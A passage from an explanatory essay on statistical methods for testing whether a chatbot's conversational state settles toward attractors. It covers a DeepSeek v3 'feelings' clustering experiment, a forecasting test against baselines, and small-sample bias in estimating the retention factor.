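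Even a perfect potential would predict only where a process spends its time. If every transition in the warm, neutral and curt example became ten times rarer, the potential would stay the same, but the chain would take about ten times as long to settle. A potential also can't apply to a full transcript, because a transcript only grows. For long conversations, researchers would have to test for detailed balance in a summary that has the Markov property.

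### Guessing the endpoint from the transcript

An informal online project tried a more direct approach. It gave DeepSeek v3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and, after each one, asked the model what it was "feeling". The embeddings of the answers formed five clusters, which the project tentatively treated as attractors. The project then trained a simple classifier to predict the cluster from an embedding of the conversation, fitting it on 500 conversations and testing it on another 500 in each of 20 random splits.

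The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.505. If chance agreement were 25%, for example, the classifier would be right 63% of the time. The classifier did better than guessing, but the clusters may not be attractors. Each conversation produced only one answer, so there is no way to tell whether the model approached a cluster over several turns or returned to it after a disturbance. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster was "sensual", so the classifier may mostly be recognising topics. *The Assistant Axis* faces a similar problem when it predicts persona position from user messages. The clusters may also depend on the wording of the question, and asking a different question would test this.

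### A fair test

A fair test would use the early turns of some conversations to predict the later turns of others on different topics. Suppose researchers have 40 topics. They fit the linear model to turns 1 to 10 of conversations on 30 of them. For the other ten topics, they look only at the first ten turns, write down their forecasts for turns 11 to 30, and then let the conversations continue. The forecast for k turns ahead is

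μ + φ^k (x(10) − μ),

where μ is the long-run level and x(10) is the score at turn 10.

One baseline forecast is that the score will stay where it was at turn 10, and the other is that it will equal the model's overall average. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) if the linear model is exactly right and the researchers know its constants. It uses the values from the first section (level 0.5, retention factor 0.8 and long-run spread 0.1). In the disturbed runs, something has pushed the score to 0.9 at turn 10.

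| Turn | Ordinary: model | Ordinary: no change | Ordinary: average | Disturbed: model | Disturbed: no change | Disturbed: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

In ordinary runs that have already settled, even the true model is barely more accurate than the better baseline. Predicting no change is nearly as accurate one turn ahead, and predicting the average is as accurate 20 turns ahead. The model's advantage is greatest one half-life ahead, where its typical error is 13% smaller than that of either baseline. This maximum is the same for any φ between 0 and 1, so a small improvement in ordinary runs is no reason to reject the model, and a large one suggests a data leak.

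Disturbed runs are much more informative. At turn 13, the model's typical error is less than half that of either baseline. The paired conversations proposed earlier for testing reminders would work here too. If a disturbance at turn 10 creates a gap of 0.4 between the two conversations in each pair, the linear model predicts a gap of 0.32 at turn 11 and 0.20 at turn 13. With 50 pairs, the average gap at turn 13 would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish a φ of 0.8 from one of 0.7.

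### Why ten turns give the wrong speed

The researchers would have to estimate φ, and short conversations make it look too small. Suppose a conversation's long-run level is 0.5, but its score stays between 0.55 and 0.7 for all ten turns and might average 0.62. If the researchers use that average as the long-run level, the score appears to cross the long-run level several times and return to it quickly, even though it was above the actual long-run level the whole time.

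The same thing happens with pure noise. Deviations from a series' own average sum to zero, so when one is positive, the others must average below zero. In a series of ten independent scores, any two deviations have a correlation of −1/9.

For the linear model fitted to one series of n turns, a standard approximation to the average bias is

−(1 + 3φ)/n.

With φ = 0.8 and ten turns, the bias is −0.34, so the average estimate is about 0.46, which implies a half-life of 0.9 turns instead of 3.1. The average estimate is about 0.69 after 30 turns and 0.77 after 100. This bias affects the seven-point regressions discussed earlier even more.

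The error makes a pull look stronger than it is. In the disturbance test, a φ of 0.46 would predict a gap of 0.04 at turn 13, while the true model predicts 0.20. The researchers would see the conversations return far more slowly than forecast, and might reject the linear model when only their estimate of φ was wrong.

If researchers measure each ten-turn conversation from its own average, a combined fit would remain biased even with an unlimited number of conversations, giving a φ of about 0.56. Fitting one shared level to all the conversations largely removes the bias if they do share one. If they don't, the lasting differences between them look like slow return and make the estimate of φ too high. Researchers could report both estimates, since the true value will usually lie between them, and use longer conversations if the two are far apart.
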